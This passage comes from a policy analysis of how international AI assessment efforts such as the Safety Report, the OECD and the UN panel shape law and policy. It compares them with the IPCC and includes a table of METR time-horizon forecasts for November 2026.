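Governments could collect more of the missing data themselves. According to Tanner and colleagues, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and it already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. If the center published comparable results, the official reports would depend less on a few non-profits.

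Companies also hold data on real-world use that no outside tester can produce. Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries collect this data, remove sensitive details and pass the rest on to scientists. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* wanted something similar, run by neither government nor industry.

### What official review adds

The best argument for official review is that governments act on evidence they have helped to examine. A sceptical official can dismiss a time horizon from METR as the work of one non-profit in California, but will find it harder to dismiss a report that a nominee from their own government has commented on.

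Climate policy supports this. Oppenheimer and colleagues, who are also critical of the IPCC, credit its first report with helping to start negotiations on the UN climate convention and its second with contributing to the Kyoto Protocol. A government that has approved every line of a summary also can't easily disown it later.

The AI projects have less of this advantage, because governments approve so little of what they publish. Pouget and colleagues wanted the UN to copy the IPCC and accept a slower report in return for political support. The General Assembly instead appointed 40 experts to serve in a personal capacity. That is closer to the UN committee on atomic radiation, whose reports governments review but do not approve. The Carnegie paper argued that this model would suit AI less well, because radiation science is stable and only 31 countries sit on the committee. The weakness showed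 in 2026, when the United States could decline to back the second Safety Report without going back on any text it had approved.

The OECD's definitions have had the clearest influence on law. The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system in terms very close to the OECD's revised wording of 2023, so a non-binding text helped determine which products the Act covers. The G20 also based its AI principles on the OECD's. Part of Bengio's influence has come from chairing one of the working groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI.

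Laws that use one of these projects' indicators are much harder to find. The best-known measure in AI law is training compute. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the EU adopted in 2024, before the first full Safety Report. California's 2025 law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Based on Anthropic's account of its training runs, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 would fall outside that definition. Lawmakers who set a threshold need to know when it stops working, and official reports could be a good way to inform them.

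Other signs of influence are weak. The OECD (2024) reviewed how governments had implemented and disseminated its Recommendation, but this review is evidence about the principles rather than the figures. The G7 leaders' texts of June 2026 did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, under which the OECD had piloted a reporting framework for AI companies. Tanner and colleagues note that the framework had been updated only the month before.

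Politicians may not take in a report's message even when their government has approved it in full. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas* found that British members of parliament underestimated how urgently emissions had to peak, although their government had approved the IPCC's summary line by line.

### What official review costs

Mandates and consensus make indicators slower and less precise. For example, a reader in January 2026 who used the OECD's "progress continues" scenario to make predictions for that November would have started from GPT-5's time horizon and a seven-month doubling time. By then, Cotra had put the leading model's horizon at about five hours, and METR had published a doubling time of 131 days.

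| Basis for the prediction | 50% time horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| OECD's "progress continues" scenario | About 8 hours |
| The January horizon, doubling every seven months | About 13 hours |
| The January horizon, doubling every 131 days | About 25 hours |
| METR's measurement | About 40 hours |

The doubling time explains more of the gap between the OECD's figure and the measurement than the newer starting point does, which accounts for only a small part. A reader who took both numbers from their sources in January would have come about twice as close to the measured value as one who waited for the official scenario in February. This is one comparison on a noisy measure, and the older average would have done better in a year of slow progress. But the reader who went to the sources would also have seen METR's warnings about the noise.

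These delays came from collecting evidence, drafting, reviewing and waiting for a summit, not from diplomacy. No minister held up the Safety Report, and the OECD's delegates commented on the scenarios but did not have to approve them. The projects would therefore lose little political support by moving to a faster schedule.

Oppenheimer and colleagues proposed a remedy for the climate panel that would suit AI better. They wanted full consensus reports no more than once a decade, with short reports on particular dangers written in between by small groups, "perhaps even by competing teams of experts". They also recommended expert elicitation, in which a few specialists give their own probabilities under controlled conditions without having to agree.

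The AI projects have adopted part of this. The Key Updates and the UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face break-in are short reports on narrow subjects, and the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys collect individual probabilities. But the projects lack competition, since Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. A second team with the same data and a different chair might have used the four-month doubling time, and Bengio's team would have had to explain publicly why it preferred seven months.
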